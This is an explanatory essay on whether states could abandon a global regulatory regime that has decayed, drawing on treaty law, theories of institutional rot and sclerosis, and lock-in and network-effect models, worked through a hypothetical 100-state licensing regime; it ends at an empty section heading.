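# Could the world abandon a global regulatory regime that has begun to decay?

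## What would it mean for a global set of rules to be locked in?

A global regime is a set of rules that nearly all states apply to one subject. The rules may be set out in a treaty or a common technical standard, or they may rest only on a consensus among the officials who deal with the subject. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner 1982) gave political scientists their usual definition of a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which states' expectations converge. These can be implicit, so a regime needs no signed text. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Will World Government Rot?*, points out that policy on medicine, finance, nuclear power and aviation has become similar across the world partly because officials dislike straying far from the views of their peers abroad.

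Global regulatory regimes can stop working well. Could states then abandon one, given that practically every jurisdiction (a territory that makes and enforces its own rules, usually a state) already belongs to it?

Suppose 100 states share a licensing regime for a powerful technology. Nobody may build or run the technology without a licence, and all 100 states issue licences on the same conditions. In the early years, the regime prevents harm worth 10 units a year to its members, while they lose 4 units a year to fees, delay and useful projects that never get a licence. Thirty years later, it prevents harm worth 3 units a year, and they lose 5.

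### What counts as decay

By year 30 the members would be better off with no regime, but decay starts well before that. A regime decays when the gap grows between its net benefit and that of a feasible alternative. Suppose that in year 1 no alternative was better, but by year 30 a lighter regime that licensed only the largest installations would prevent just as much harm at a cost of 1. The old regime's net benefit is then minus 2 a year and the lighter one's would be plus 2, so the gap has grown from zero to 4. Around year 15 the old regime was probably still better than none, but already decaying.

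Decay differs from what Krasner calls the weakening of a regime, in which its parts become less consistent with one another or practice departs from the rules. A licensing regime can decay without weakening, because every state may still enforce its rules strictly, and that enforcement may be the problem.

It also matters how the gap arose. The founders may have set the licensing threshold so low that it caught harmless projects from the first day. The gap is then wide in year 1 and about as wide in year 30, so the regime is bad but has not decayed. Or engineers may have found a design that cannot do the harm the founders feared, which left the rules outdated. Or the regime may have got worse through its own workings. For example, officials may have added a condition after every accident and never removed any, so that an application now runs to thousands of pages.

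Outside events and internal growth both widen the gap, so both count as decay, but they call for different remedies. A new text written for the new design would cure a regime that events had overtaken. If the trouble is the piling up of conditions, the new text will start collecting them at its first accident. (This is the possibility behind Hanson's question whether world government rots.)

### What counts as lock-in

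Two literatures use the word "lock-in", one about the very long-term future and one about markets for things like video recorders.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a Forethought essay by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman on what artificial general intelligence would make possible, gives a careful definition of lock-in. A feature of the world is locked in at a given moment if there was notable uncertainty before that moment about how the feature would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards, because far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability. Human extinction is one example. They chose this over an earlier definition by the philosopher Toby Ord, for whom lock-in meant that key aspects of a civilisation's future had become almost impossible to change, because applying Ord's definition requires settling who would be unable to change them and which options each party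 has, which is often hard.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill calls their definition the best available but finds the term "locked in" awkward, because it suggests that change is impossible. In some of the cases he considers central, the people in power could change their minds and alter society, but never do. All 100 states in the licensing regime can likewise end it whenever they jointly choose to. The same is true of the parties to any treaty, so if lock-in required that change be impossible, no treaty could ever be locked in.

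For a body of rules, though, the uncertainty definition is too broad. A licensing regime that everyone keeps for a century because it works would count as locked in from the day its success became predictable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly concede that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one's current best guess from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to changing its mind. They are also mostly concerned with periods of millions of years, for instance under institutions that AI systems enforce, whereas being stuck with a bad licensing regime for a few decades would be bad enough.

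So the useful sense of "locked in" for regimes is narrower. A regime is locked in when it will very probably persist even though its members would gain from replacing it. "Very probably" keeps MacAskill's point because it concerns what the members will do rather than what they could do. "Would gain" excludes rules that last because they still benefit their members.

Whether the old rules are still worth keeping depends on the reversal cost, which is everything lost in moving to new ones, including the risk during the change. The lighter regime in the example is worth 4 a year more than the old one. If the reversal cost is 20, the gains cover it in five years (ignoring interest), and members who still don't switch may be locked in. If it is 400, that takes a century, and states may be keeping the old rules because switching isn't worth it.

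In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis draw a similar distinction for markets. An early choice may have lasting effects that do no harm. It may turn out badly although nobody could have known better at the time, which they call regrettable and costly to change, but not inefficient in any meaningful sense. Or people may be stuck with it although a better option is known and feasible. For example, owners of VHS video recorders might all be happier if everyone switched to the rival Beta format, even though each prefers VHS as long as the others have it. (Liebowitz and Margolis deny that this happened.) Only the third case is lock-in as defined above, and they think it very difficult to establish that such cases exist.

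Part of their scepticism rests on treating the cost of arranging a switch like any other cost. If it is too high, they conclude that no feasible alternative existed. Taken far enough, this reasoning rules out lock-in by definition, because whatever persists must have been too costly to change. It is more convincing for millions of people with video recorders, who cannot easily learn one another's plans, than for 100 governments whose delegates could meet in one hall. The reversal cost should include the years and money that a renegotiation would take, but not the fact that each government is waiting for the others. That waiting is a reason why the members fail to collect a gain, and counting it as a cost would assume that there was no gain to collect.

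### How a regime can end

The licensing regime can change or lapse in several ways. Its members can amend it, or replace it by moving together to a different regime. Some members can exit, either formally by withdrawing or in practice by ceasing to apply the rules. The members can also dissolve the regime without replacing it, or everyone can stop following it while the text stays in force.

Amending a regime often doesn't replace it. For Krasner, new rules and procedures are changes within a regime as long as its principles and norms survive. The regime itself changes only when its principles or norms change. Raising the licensing threshold would therefore be a change within the regime, but dropping the principle that people need permission to use the technology would be a change of regime, even if diplomats drafted it as an amendment.

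If the regime is an informal consensus, no procedure governs how states amend or leave it. If it is a treaty, the starting point is the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has been in force since 1980 and has 119 parties. LegaCarta's guide to the text, also titled *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, describes it as a codification of existing customary law, which would mean that its rules also bind states that haven't joined. But the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Terminating Treaties* (2012), treats it as an open question whether the rules on exit are customary law. The Convention's rules on amendment and exit are mostly defaults, which apply only where a treaty has no provisions of its own. Suppose that the licensing treaty has none.

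**Amendment.** Every party has a right to take part in negotiating an amendment, but the result binds only the parties that accept it. The commentary to the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, the 1966 text on which the Convention rests, explains the rule by noting that treaties had acquired so many parties that waiting for all of them to agree had become virtually impossible. An amendment can therefore split the regime. If 70 of the 100 states adopt the lighter rules, those rules govern dealings among the 70, while the old treaty still governs dealings among the other 30 and between the two groups. That leaves 2,535 of the 4,950 pairs of states under the old rules. Each of the 70 also still owes the 30 the old, stricter licensing duty, and it can't meet that duty toward the 30 alone, because it either licenses the small installations on its territory or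 doesn't.

Some of a treaty's parties may also modify it among themselves if the treaty does not forbid this, the other parties' rights and duties stay the same, and the change is compatible with the purpose of the treaty as a whole. The International Law Commission gave the substantive provisions of a disarmament treaty as an example of what such a side agreement may not change. Rules that restrain a dangerous technology look similar, so side agreements may not be able to change them either.

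**Dissolution and replacement.** Ending the treaty requires the consent of all the parties. The International Law Commission reasoned that termination, unlike amendment, strips every party of all its rights, so every party has to agree. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a later treaty on the same subject terminates the earlier one if all the parties to the earlier one conclude it. That rule does not apply if even one party stays out. A treaty also does not lapse merely because its membership has fallen below the number required for it to enter into force.

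**Exit.** When a treaty has no clause on withdrawal, a party may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then only on at least twelve months' notice. This rule leaves a disagreement unresolved. As Helfer recounts, Gerald Fitzmaurice, who reported to the Commission in 1957, presumed that, with a few exceptions, such treaties bind until all the parties agree otherwise. His successor, Humphrey Waldock, proposed that states could leave treaties on technical co-operation, but that treaties of disarmament or for the maintenance of peace would run indefinitely. A licensing regime for a powerful technology could plausibly fall into either category.

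In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no party could withdraw. The Secretary-General held that withdrawal would require the consent of every other party, and Denmark, for one, refused. In 2000, North Korea submitted its overdue report under the treaty.

The Convention allows a state to leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. This ground would probably not help a state leave a regime merely because its benefits no longer justify its burdens, since the obligations themselves would not have changed.

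Most treaties make leaving easier than the default rules do. Helfer cites a random sample of 142 agreements, mostly between two states, of which 60 per cent had an exit clause, though more than half of the security agreements had none. Unless the treaty says otherwise, a state that uses such a clause must leave the whole treaty, even if it objects to only one chapter, and it remains responsible for earlier breaches and bound by any duty that also exists in customary law. Helfer also counted 1,546 withdrawals from the 5,416 multilateral agreements registered with the UN between 1945 and 2004. But these involved only 191 agreements, about eight withdrawals each, and a multilateral treaty normally stays in force for the other parties when one state withdraws.

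Desuetude is the legal term for the lapse of a rule through disuse. The International Law Commission considered listing it as a separate way for treaties to end but decided against it. In its view, disuse ends a treaty only if the parties' conduct implies that they have all consented to abandon the treaty.

Breaches alone do not show that states have abandoned a regime. Krasner observes that spies who pose as diplomats and bug embassies weaken the regime that protects envoys, but that their secrecy indicates that nobody is challenging its basic norms. The seizure of American diplomats in Iran, by groups acting with the government's approval, challenged those norms directly. By the same reasoning, unlicensed installations hidden from inspectors would suggest that states still recognised the licensing norm. If 99 of 100 governments openly stopped issuing licences, the regime would be finished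 in practice, but it would be hard to infer that all 100 had consented to end the treaty, and the one government still issuing licences could invoke it against the rest.

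## Why might a global regime get worse with age?

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson distinguishes systems that improve over time from systems that rot. The first group includes the Earth's biosphere, which has slowly accumulated innovations and spread into more niches, and industries in which many different firms compete. The second includes individual organisms, large software systems, legal codes and empires. Hanson leaves open which group global governance belongs to, but more of his examples are systems that rot, and he wants people to count rot among the possible downsides of governing at world scale.

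The two groups are connected. A biosphere consists of organisms that die, and an innovative industry consists of firms that slow down as they age. Both renew themselves because new organisms and firms keep replacing old ones. Ageing would therefore matter little if several regimes covered the same subject and states could move from the worse ones to the better ones. But a global regime is the only one covering its subject, like a firm that is the whole industry, so if it ages, no other regime makes up for the loss.

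But does it age? Several different things could make it do so, and they don't all work in the same way.

### Rules that depend on other rules

Hanson thinks that legal systems age the way software does. In his account, programmers add features and adapt a system to new hardware and new customers, mostly haphazardly. Each change ties together parts that used to be separate, which makes the next change harder, so people make fewer changes and the system becomes rigid. Programmers can streamline the structure, which they call refactoring, but this only delays the problem, and the owners nearly always discard the system eventually and write a new one.

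As a regime adds conditions, the number of dependencies between them grows faster than the number of conditions. Suppose that the licensing regime of the 100 states starts with 20 conditions and has 200 by year 30, and that any two conditions have a 1 per cent chance of depending on each other, so that whoever changes one must revise the other. Twenty conditions make 190 pairs and about 2 dependencies. Two hundred conditions make 19,900 pairs and about 199 dependencies, so a tenfold increase in conditions brings a roughly hundredfold increase in dependencies.

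The dependencies also form chains. In year 30, the average condition depends on two others, which in turn depend on others. If these dependencies are distributed at random, about 80 per cent of the conditions belong to one connected block, and an official who changes one of them may have to check about 160. No such block existed in year 1. Dividing the 200 conditions into ten self-contained chapters would cut the number of dependencies to about 19. This is the idea behind Hanson's closing question of whether keeping global rules very simple and modular would be enough.

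Hanson cites studies showing that software decays but none showing that law does. His example of legal refactoring is the emperor Justinian, who arranged for a simpler Roman code. That example suggests that refactoring law requires somebody with authority over the whole text, and the parties to a treaty have nobody with that authority.

### Groups that gather around the rules

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson gave a different reason for decline. People with a common interest do not automatically organise to pursue it, because each can enjoy the result without contributing. Small groups organise more easily because their members notice who isn't contributing.

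Suppose the members of an industry group receive 1 per cent of national income. If the group campaigns for a reform worth $100 million to the country, its members get $1 million and bear the whole cost of the campaign. If it campaigns instead for a licensing condition that brings its members $10 million and costs the country $30 million, spread evenly, their share of that cost is $0.3 million. The second campaign is far more attractive to them, although the country loses by it.

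Even small groups take time to form, so a stable society accumulates more of them over the decades, along with the rules they have obtained. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, compare rules to pebbles tossed into a stream. Each has a negligible effect on the flow, but enough of them make a dam, so the buildup could matter even if every rule looks reasonable by itself. Bargaining among many groups is also slow, which delays even decisions that would benefit every group. Olson called the condition institutional sclerosis. He expected growth to pick up after coups and revolutions if stability followed, because upheaval breaks up the groups.

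The groups around a worldwide licensing regime might include the firms that already hold licences and the consultants who prepare applications. It is unclear whether they would organise better or worse at that scale. An industry of three firms is a small group wherever the firms are, but thousands of small operators in 100 countries would struggle to share the cost of a campaign. Olson's grim remedy would certainly work less well, because a revolution in one country would break up the groups there but not in the other 99.

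### Rules that stand still while technology moves

Rules can also become outdated even if nobody adds to them. In *Why Excess Regulation?*, a June 2026 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that systems differ in "adaption power", or how fast they can find and adopt better alternatives. Markets have a lot of it and regulators have little, yet regulators steer markets much more than the reverse, partly because people condemn market influence on regulators as corruption. Hanson thinks this is bad for adaptation overall, and that most specific regulations are worse than the private arrangements that would probably arise without them.

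Hanson argues that the slow adapters ended up in charge mainly because of war. War favoured large states that could tax, conscript and resist interference from below, while the need to settle disputes favoured courts that the disputants could not sway. Later, states merged local cultures into national ones to strengthen support for their wars, and people who felt they belonged to one community began regulating each other's behaviour. On this account, excess regulation is a side effect of powers that governments acquired for other purposes.

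A reader of Overcoming Bias asked for whom capitalism is adaptive, and at whose expense. This is a fair question, because a factory that finds a cheaper way to dump its waste in a lake has adapted quickly, but at the expense of people who use the lake. Another reader pointed out that predictable rules can be worth more than good ones. Hanson's own example of the courts supports these critics, since a court that adapted quickly to what litigants wanted would be useless. So it isn't a fault in itself for a slow system to govern a fast one.

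A lag between rules and technology counts as decay only if it gets worse over time. Suppose that engineers bring out a new generation of the licensed technology every two years, and that states update the rules every ten years to fit the latest technology. The rules are then five years out of date on average, or two and a half generations, and this is as true in the first decade as in the tenth. The lag gets worse only if the technology advances faster, if being a generation behind does more damage, or if revisions become rarer. Tangled rules and entrenched groups could well make revisions rarer, and a lag that was once tolerable would then grow.

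### No rivals to keep up with

Hanson also argues that as outside competition weakens, large political systems become freer to focus on internal conflicts and on rent seeking, which means pursuing income through political favour instead of production. The absence of rivals removes a reason to untangle rules and curb lobbies, because no government can see another doing better under different rules. It does not itself create these problems, which are also common in national regimes.

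*Why Excess Regulation?* suggests a further reason for worry, though Hanson doesn't spell it out there. If he is right that badly organised states tended to lose wars, then national governments have passed a harsh test, and global regimes have never faced a comparable one.

His evidence on competition comes from industries, which innovate much less when a very small number of firms dominate them. Both studies he cites concern an "inverted U", in which innovation peaks at an intermediate degree of competition. They are therefore evidence against monopoly, but they don't imply that more rivals are always better.

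*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates agrarian states and shows what may happen to political systems that outgrow their rivals. In its standard runs, about 30 per cent of states collapsed from within and growing neighbours annexed the rest. The larger a state became, the fewer rivals could invade it. Yet the very large states did not last correspondingly long, and all the largest empires collapsed from within. This result depends on the model's assumption that a state's elite grows until it has used up its opportunities. The simulation therefore suggests how states that already tend to decay would fare without rivals, but it doesn't show whether a treaty, which has no such elite, would decay at all.

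### Do old states and old firms fare worse?

Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, tested the analogy with empires using survival analysis, the method researchers use to study the risk of death in ageing people. An earlier study of 42 empires had found that an empire's age did not affect its risk of ending, which was the same in its tenth year as in its two-hundredth.

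Scheffer and colleagues had more data, covering 324 premodern states from 2000 BC to AD 1800 and 291 polities from a second database, Seshat. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports a similar pattern in both datasets, with the risk of ending rising over the first two centuries and then staying roughly constant at a high level. A state that had reached 400 was in no more danger than one of 200, whereas a person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). Nearly all of today's global regimes are younger than two centuries, so if the pattern applies to them at all, their risk would still be rising.

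The rise in risk with age may partly come from missing data. Wand (2024) suggests that states which collapsed within a few years of their founding may have left too little behind for historians to count them. This is a serious objection, because the whole finding depends on how few states collapsed early. Including the missing states would raise the early risk and flatten the curve. *Cliophysics*, a study of African polities, found that in some countries the risk of failure followed a U shape, high at first, then steady, then high again.

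The definition of an end also matters. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, describes the larger database as a work in progress with rough dates. Its endings include full collapses, but also changes of dynasty in China and Rome's change from republic to empire. Some of these may have been improvements. The University of Exeter's announcement of the study mentions past societies that survived crises and lasted much longer, but only by reinventing themselves.

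A deeper problem is that survival analysis measures how often things end, while the worry about a global regime is that it will perform badly and not end. If old states really are more likely to fall, people found ways to get rid of them, which is the opposite of lock-in. It would be much more alarming if old, badly performing regimes very rarely ended. The lifespans of international organisations would be more relevant evidence on this than those of ancient kingdoms.

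The same problem arises with firms. Hanson concedes that their death rate does not seem to depend on their age. (Individual firms could still weaken over time, since the frail ones die early and the older group is left with the sturdy ones.) He instead concludes that individual firms rot from evidence that older firms grow more slowly. But a firm that already has most of the customers can't grow fast even if it is healthy, and a regime that nearly every state has joined can hardly grow at all.

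### Do economies slow down as groups and rules pile up?

Olson tested his theory on the American states. He measured a state's age from its admission to the Union. For the former Confederate states, he counted from the end of the Civil War because he assumed that Reconstruction had rebuilt their institutions. Older states had more labor union members and slower income growth, and states with more union members also grew more slowly.

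Oates and Wallis, in *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?*, repeated the analysis with data covering the twentieth century and found no convincing evidence that older states grow more slowly, other things being equal. Younger states typically had relatively large governments, which Olson's theory would not predict. The theory held up only when Oates and Wallis attributed all migration between states to the forces Olson described. Some people surely moved for other reasons, perhaps for Arizona's sunshine, and growth from those moves is little evidence about the effects of interest groups.

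Other tests were more favourable to Olson. Lane and Ersson (1986), in *Political Institutions, Public Policy and Economic Growth*, confirmed his emphasis on institutionalisation for the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Heckelman (2007), in *Explaining the Rain*, reviewed more than 50 works and judged that they generally support the theory, though not universally. But Heckelman notes that only a handful had directly tested whether interest groups accumulate in stable societies. Most related stability to growth without looking closely at the groups. Hager (2020), in *Special Interest Groups and Growth*, combined the conflicting results in a meta-analysis and suggested that the theory is too broad for econometric methods to settle. For global regimes, whether lobbies build up around a set of rules and stop members from changing it matters more than whether national income slows down.

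In a 2016 working paper, Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto tried to estimate the economic cost of accumulating rules by fitting a growth model to 22 American industries from 1977 to 2012. They measured regulation with RegData, a database that counts words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules and estimates which industries each passage affects. In their model, firms that spend money on compliance invest less in innovation, and the loss compounds. They estimated that the growth of regulation since 1980 had slowed economic growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year, leaving the economy $4 trillion smaller in 2012 than it would have been under the rules of 1980.

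The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours regulation, attacked this figure in *New Study Brings ‘Trickle Down’ Illogic to Regulatory ‘Costs’ Estimates*. Its main complaints were that the estimate left out the benefits of rules, that counting words overstates their effects, and that firms spared the cost of compliance might not invest the money productively. Its counterexample is a 1978 rule on cotton dust, which causes a lung disease in textile workers. Cases fell from about 50,000 in the early 1970s to around 700 in the mid-1980s, and the new equipment that firms bought to comply also helped raise the industry's productivity growth from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent a year. One good rule doesn't refute an estimate of the net effect of thousands, but the complaint about benefits is sound, because a smaller economy with far less lung disease may be worth having. The Regulatory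 Review's *Considering Cumulative Regulatory Costs in Economic Analysis* (2019) reports that the Congressional Research Service saw conceptual and methodological difficulties in a different study that also derived total costs from an index of regulation.

Goldschlag and Tabarrok used the same database to test whether regulation explained why Americans were starting fewer businesses. New establishments fell from 13.7 per cent of the total in 1980 to 11.7 per cent just before the Great Recession, while federal rules multiplied. If accumulated rules were responsible, heavily regulated industries should have slowed down more, and the amount of regulation varies widely. By the RegData index, waste management faces more than ten times as much as courier services. They found no significant relationship between regulation and dynamism, which had declined in heavily and lightly regulated industries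 alike. They measured the turnover of firms and jobs, while Coffey and his co-authors measured output, so both findings could be true.

*The Causal Effect of Regulations on Economic Growth*, from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, combines the two lines of work. It uses the ages of American states to isolate the effect of their regulation, and estimates that 10 per cent more restrictions cut a typical state's yearly growth by about one-seventh, for example from 2.1 to 1.8 per cent. The method assumes that older states have more rules because of Olson's sclerosis, so it can't confirm his theory. The estimate would also be misleading if young states grow faster for reasons unrelated to regulation, and migration seems to be one such reason.

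Even if the larger estimates are right, they describe the United States, where federal rules piled up while firms and the government competed with the rest of the world. Competition evidently doesn't stop rules from accumulating, so a global regime may lose less by having no rivals than Hanson's analogy with monopoly suggests.

### Regimes that learn

Aviation, which is on Hanson's list of fields where policy has converged across the world, is a good candidate for a regime that has improved with age. Flying has become far safer over the decades in which states have shared safety standards. When an airliner crashes, investigators look for the cause and publish what they find, and regulators elsewhere can change their rules without waiting for a crash of their own. A common regime helps here because it pools experience of events too rare for most countries to learn from alone. But better engines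 and navigation have also made flying safer, and we can't tell from the falling accident rate whether other rules would have worked as well for less money.

Regulators are also more likely to notice rules that are too lax than rules that are too strict, because crashes are investigated and aircraft that were never built are not. A regime that learned only from accidents could therefore become safer while adding costs that the extra safety doesn't justify.

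Hanson's case is also weaker because software gets tangled through constant changes, whereas states seldom amend treaties. A treaty that nobody can amend does not accumulate conditions, although it does fall behind technology. If a technical committee can revise the rules every year, the regime can keep up, but its rulebook will probably grow. A regime therefore tends to have only one of these problems, though it would have both if its committee could add conditions easily but needed nearly everyone's agreement to remove them.

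### Rot or obsolescence?

A regime may decay because the world has moved on, which is ordinary obsolescence, or through its own workings, which is rot.

The clearest sign of decay would be a regime that gets worse while the technology it regulates stays the same. If the licensed installations have not changed in 15 years, but applications have grown from 50 pages to 3,000 without any fall in accidents, obsolescence can't explain the decline. An obsolete regime should get worse when engineers produce something new, then stay about the same until they do so again.

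Records of amendments would also help. If members took two years to agree on a change of a certain size in the regime's first decade and seven years to agree on one of similar size in its third, the regime is losing its ability to adapt, regardless of how the technology is changing. The comparison would first have to account for growth in membership, because 100 states take longer to agree than 40, even when their treaty is new.

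The most direct test is to write a new text and see how soon the gap reopens. States can run this test on the whole regime only by replacing it. They could get an earlier hint if a single member rewrote its national licensing code from scratch, by counting how many pages the code had gained after ten years.

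## Why do states keep rules that most of them would no longer choose?

Suppose the licensing regime has decayed, all 100 governments know it, and their diplomats have lighter rules ready to sign. Most governments would choose the lighter rules if they were starting afresh. They may still keep the old ones for decades, partly because each government's best choice depends on what the others do and a few governments may be able to block the rest from switching.

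### Rules that gain value as they spread

A railway benefits when connecting railways use the same track gauge, because its trains can then run on their lines. *Path Dependence*, an article in an encyclopedia of economic history, gives this as an example of a network externality, where each user of a technique gains when others adopt it too. Licences can work the same way. If 100 states set the same conditions and recognise one another's licences, a firm licensed in one can sell in the other 99.

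Economists call this a case of increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that a market of this kind would go to whichever firm got off to a good start, according to *W. Brian Arthur*, the Santa Fe Institute's profile of the economist who did most to develop the idea. But nobody could tell which firm that would be. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) treats the early lead as a matter of chance. People in the model choose between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Small random events put one technology ahead, and its lead grows because each new adopter makes it more attractive to the next. The economy may end up with an inferior technology that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily dislodge.

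*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson 2000) illustrates path dependence with an urn holding one red ball and one black ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The final mix could be almost anything, but it settles early. The first draw moves the share of red balls from a half to either a third or two-thirds, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point.

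The best-known example of an early choice that lasted is the QWERTY keyboard. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that typists learned the layout most offices had, and offices bought the layout most typists knew. Critics deny that a better alternative lost out, both in this case and in several other famous ones. Their objection matters for whether the outcome was bad, but much less for whether early choices last.

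Arthur identified four sources of increasing returns, all of which could be present in the licensing regime. The states have already paid for drafting the rules and setting up inspectorates. Officials and firms have learned to work with the rules. Each state gains from having the same rules as its trading partners. A government that expects the others to keep the rules has little reason to prepare for different ones.

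Pierson thinks these effects are often stronger in politics than in markets. A company with a better product can take customers from an established one, but public institutions seldom face such rivals. Politicians also have short time horizons. In 1981, an adviser urged David Stockman, the American budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security. Stockman did not want to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Replacing a regime presents the same difficulty, because the burdens of switching come first and most of the benefits go to later governments. The people who design institutions also often make them hard to change, so that their opponents can't undo the work after the next election.

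Governments have one advantage over markets in that they can order everyone to switch at once. Pierson gives the example of Britain's adoption of the metric system, where the main problem was getting people to switch together. No authority could order 100 states to do this.

### Why a regime is easier to keep than to build

In *After Hegemony*, the political scientist Robert Keohane applied similar reasoning to international regimes. He argued that they are easier to maintain than to create, so a regime may survive in conditions where states could not have created it.

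Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, summarises why Keohane and later writers in the same tradition thought states keep rules they would no longer choose. Regimes are hard to negotiate, so states will put up with a mediocre one as long as the information it gives them is worth more than the resources needed to maintain it. A regime also tends to become more valuable as states gain experience with it and adjust their conduct to it. People invest on the assumption that the rules will last. And once states have an organisation, giving it a new problem is easier than founding another. Keohane (1982) had already argued in *The demand for international regimes* that regimes which give governments good information about one another "create demand for their own continuance".

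Keohane was mostly explaining why durable regimes are useful. They could allow co-operation to outlast the decline of the powerful state that first organised it. Several of his reasons are real disadvantages of abandoning a regime, so his argument explains why old regimes persist, but it doesn't establish that their members would gain from replacing them.

The question may also overstate how long such rules persist. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted 561 intergovernmental organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005, of which 218, or 39 per cent, no longer existed by 2015. States also often preferred creating a new organisation to reforming an old one. But the count covers organisations with a headquarters or secretariat, and an organisation can close while its rules continue under a successor, so the share of regimes whose rules states gave up could be well below 39 per cent.

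### Waiting for the others

This example leaves out the earlier figures for harm and fees to show how sharing rules can keep states from switching to new ones. Suppose each state receives 100 units multiplied by the share of states that use the same rules as it does, plus 30 if it adopts the new rules. Each state gets 100 while all use the old rules, and would get 130 if all used the new ones.

| States that have moved | Each mover gets | Each stayer gets |
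|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 99 |
| 20 | 50 | 80 |
| 35 | 65 | 65 |
| 50 | 80 | 50 |
| 70 | 100 | 30 |
| 100 | 130 | none left |

A state that leaves the old arrangement by itself gets 31 and gives up about 100. States that leave do better than those that stay only once more than 35 of the 100 states have left, and the rest then have a reason to follow. But if only 36 left, each would get 66, which is more than the 64 each remaining state would get but far less than the 100 every state had at the start. Those that leave do better than they did at the start only if more than 70 leave.

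If the old regime's members impose a penalty of 20 on every leaver, the two thresholds rise to 45 and 90 per cent. Decay lowers them. With no penalty, if the advantage of the new rules grew from 30 to 60, movers would do better than stayers once 20 per cent of states had moved, instead of 35. But a regime can decay a long way before any state leaves, because a state would leave alone only if the new rules were worth at least 99 more than the old ones, which is about as much as all the benefits of sharing the old rules.

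This arithmetic applies to rules that are valuable because many states share them. Other regimes require states to give up something profitable, and each state benefits from the restraint of the rest. If only one state left such a regime, it would do better than those that stayed, so the difficulty would be keeping members in. A licensing regime probably has features of both, since a state may want access to foreign markets and also want its own firms to escape the licensing conditions.

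In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed that identical, fully informed states would not stay at 100 when they could all have 130. Suppose the states choose one after another, publicly and for good. If 99 have moved, the last one moves too, because it gets 130 by moving and 1 by staying. The second-to-last state can foresee this, so it moves if the 98 before it have moved. The same reasoning applies back to the first state, which moves because it knows that everyone will follow.

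The argument fails if the first state doesn't know how the others feel about the new rules. It gets 130 if they all follow and 31 if none do, whereas staying is worth 100, so it should move only if it thinks they are at least about 70 per cent likely to follow. If all 100 states want the new rules but each puts that chance at 60 per cent, none will move first. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia: a group fails to switch to an option that would be better for it, because each member is waiting for the others.

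Conflicting interests can also keep old rules in place. Suppose the new rules are worth 30 units more to each of 75 states but 10 less to each of the other 25. A complete switch would bring a net gain of 2,000 units. The 25 would prefer that nobody switched, but they would follow if the 75 went first, because each would then get 90 under the new rules and 25 under the old. In Farrell and Saloner's model, talking beforehand removes the inertia when everyone privately wants to switch, but worsens it when interests differ. A state that announces its opposition may discourage others from moving first, even though it would have followed them.

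A later paper, *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986), deals with switches that take time. The first to adopt the new standard then bear an unfair share of the losses from incompatibility. Suppose ten states switch in each of the first four years. Those 40 are then doing better than the rest, so the other 60 switch in the fifth year. By then, compared with the old arrangement, each of the first ten has lost 180 units and each of the last 60 has lost 100. Every state would like the switch to happen, but each would like to be in the last group. The paper also describes the opposite danger, excess momentum, in which newcomers rush to a new standard and strand people who still depend on the old one.

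### Is this kind of lock-in rare?

Liebowitz and Margolis count lock-in as inefficient only when a better option is known and feasible. They expect such cases to be rare because people can profit from ending them. The owner of a better technology can sell it cheaply to the first users and recover the loss once everybody has joined. Patents and capital markets let the owner profit from waiting. Spulber, in *Unlocking Technology*, goes further, arguing that consumers can solve the problem by co-ordinating and that firms have an incentive to make their products work together when this is efficient.

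Pierson replies that nobody can patent an institution. Nobody owns the lighter licensing rules, so an investor who paid the first 36 states to adopt them couldn't collect from the other 64. Far-sighted markets also depend on institutions such as property rights, so they can't be what made those institutions good.

But governments could make leaving easier by agreeing to recognise licences under both sets of rules. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four ways for users of different products to reach a common standard: adopting one independently, negotiating, following a leader or using converters. The agreement on licences would be a converter. If each kind of licence kept half its value under the other rules, states that moved would do better than those that stayed once 20 per cent had moved, instead of 35 per cent. If it kept a little over 70 per cent, a single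 state could leave without loss.

Negotiation would be simpler still. Diplomats could write a treaty that takes effect only once 71 states have ratified it. No state would then risk ending up with 31, because even the smallest possible group of movers would get 101 each. Treaties often have thresholds of this kind. So where every state would gain and each is only waiting for the rest, the sceptics are probably right that lock-in should be rare, because a conference can fix it. A conference is much less likely to resolve a disagreement. If 25 states expect to lose 10 each, they won't vote for the new rules just because they learn that the other 75 want them.

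### When the old rules continue by default

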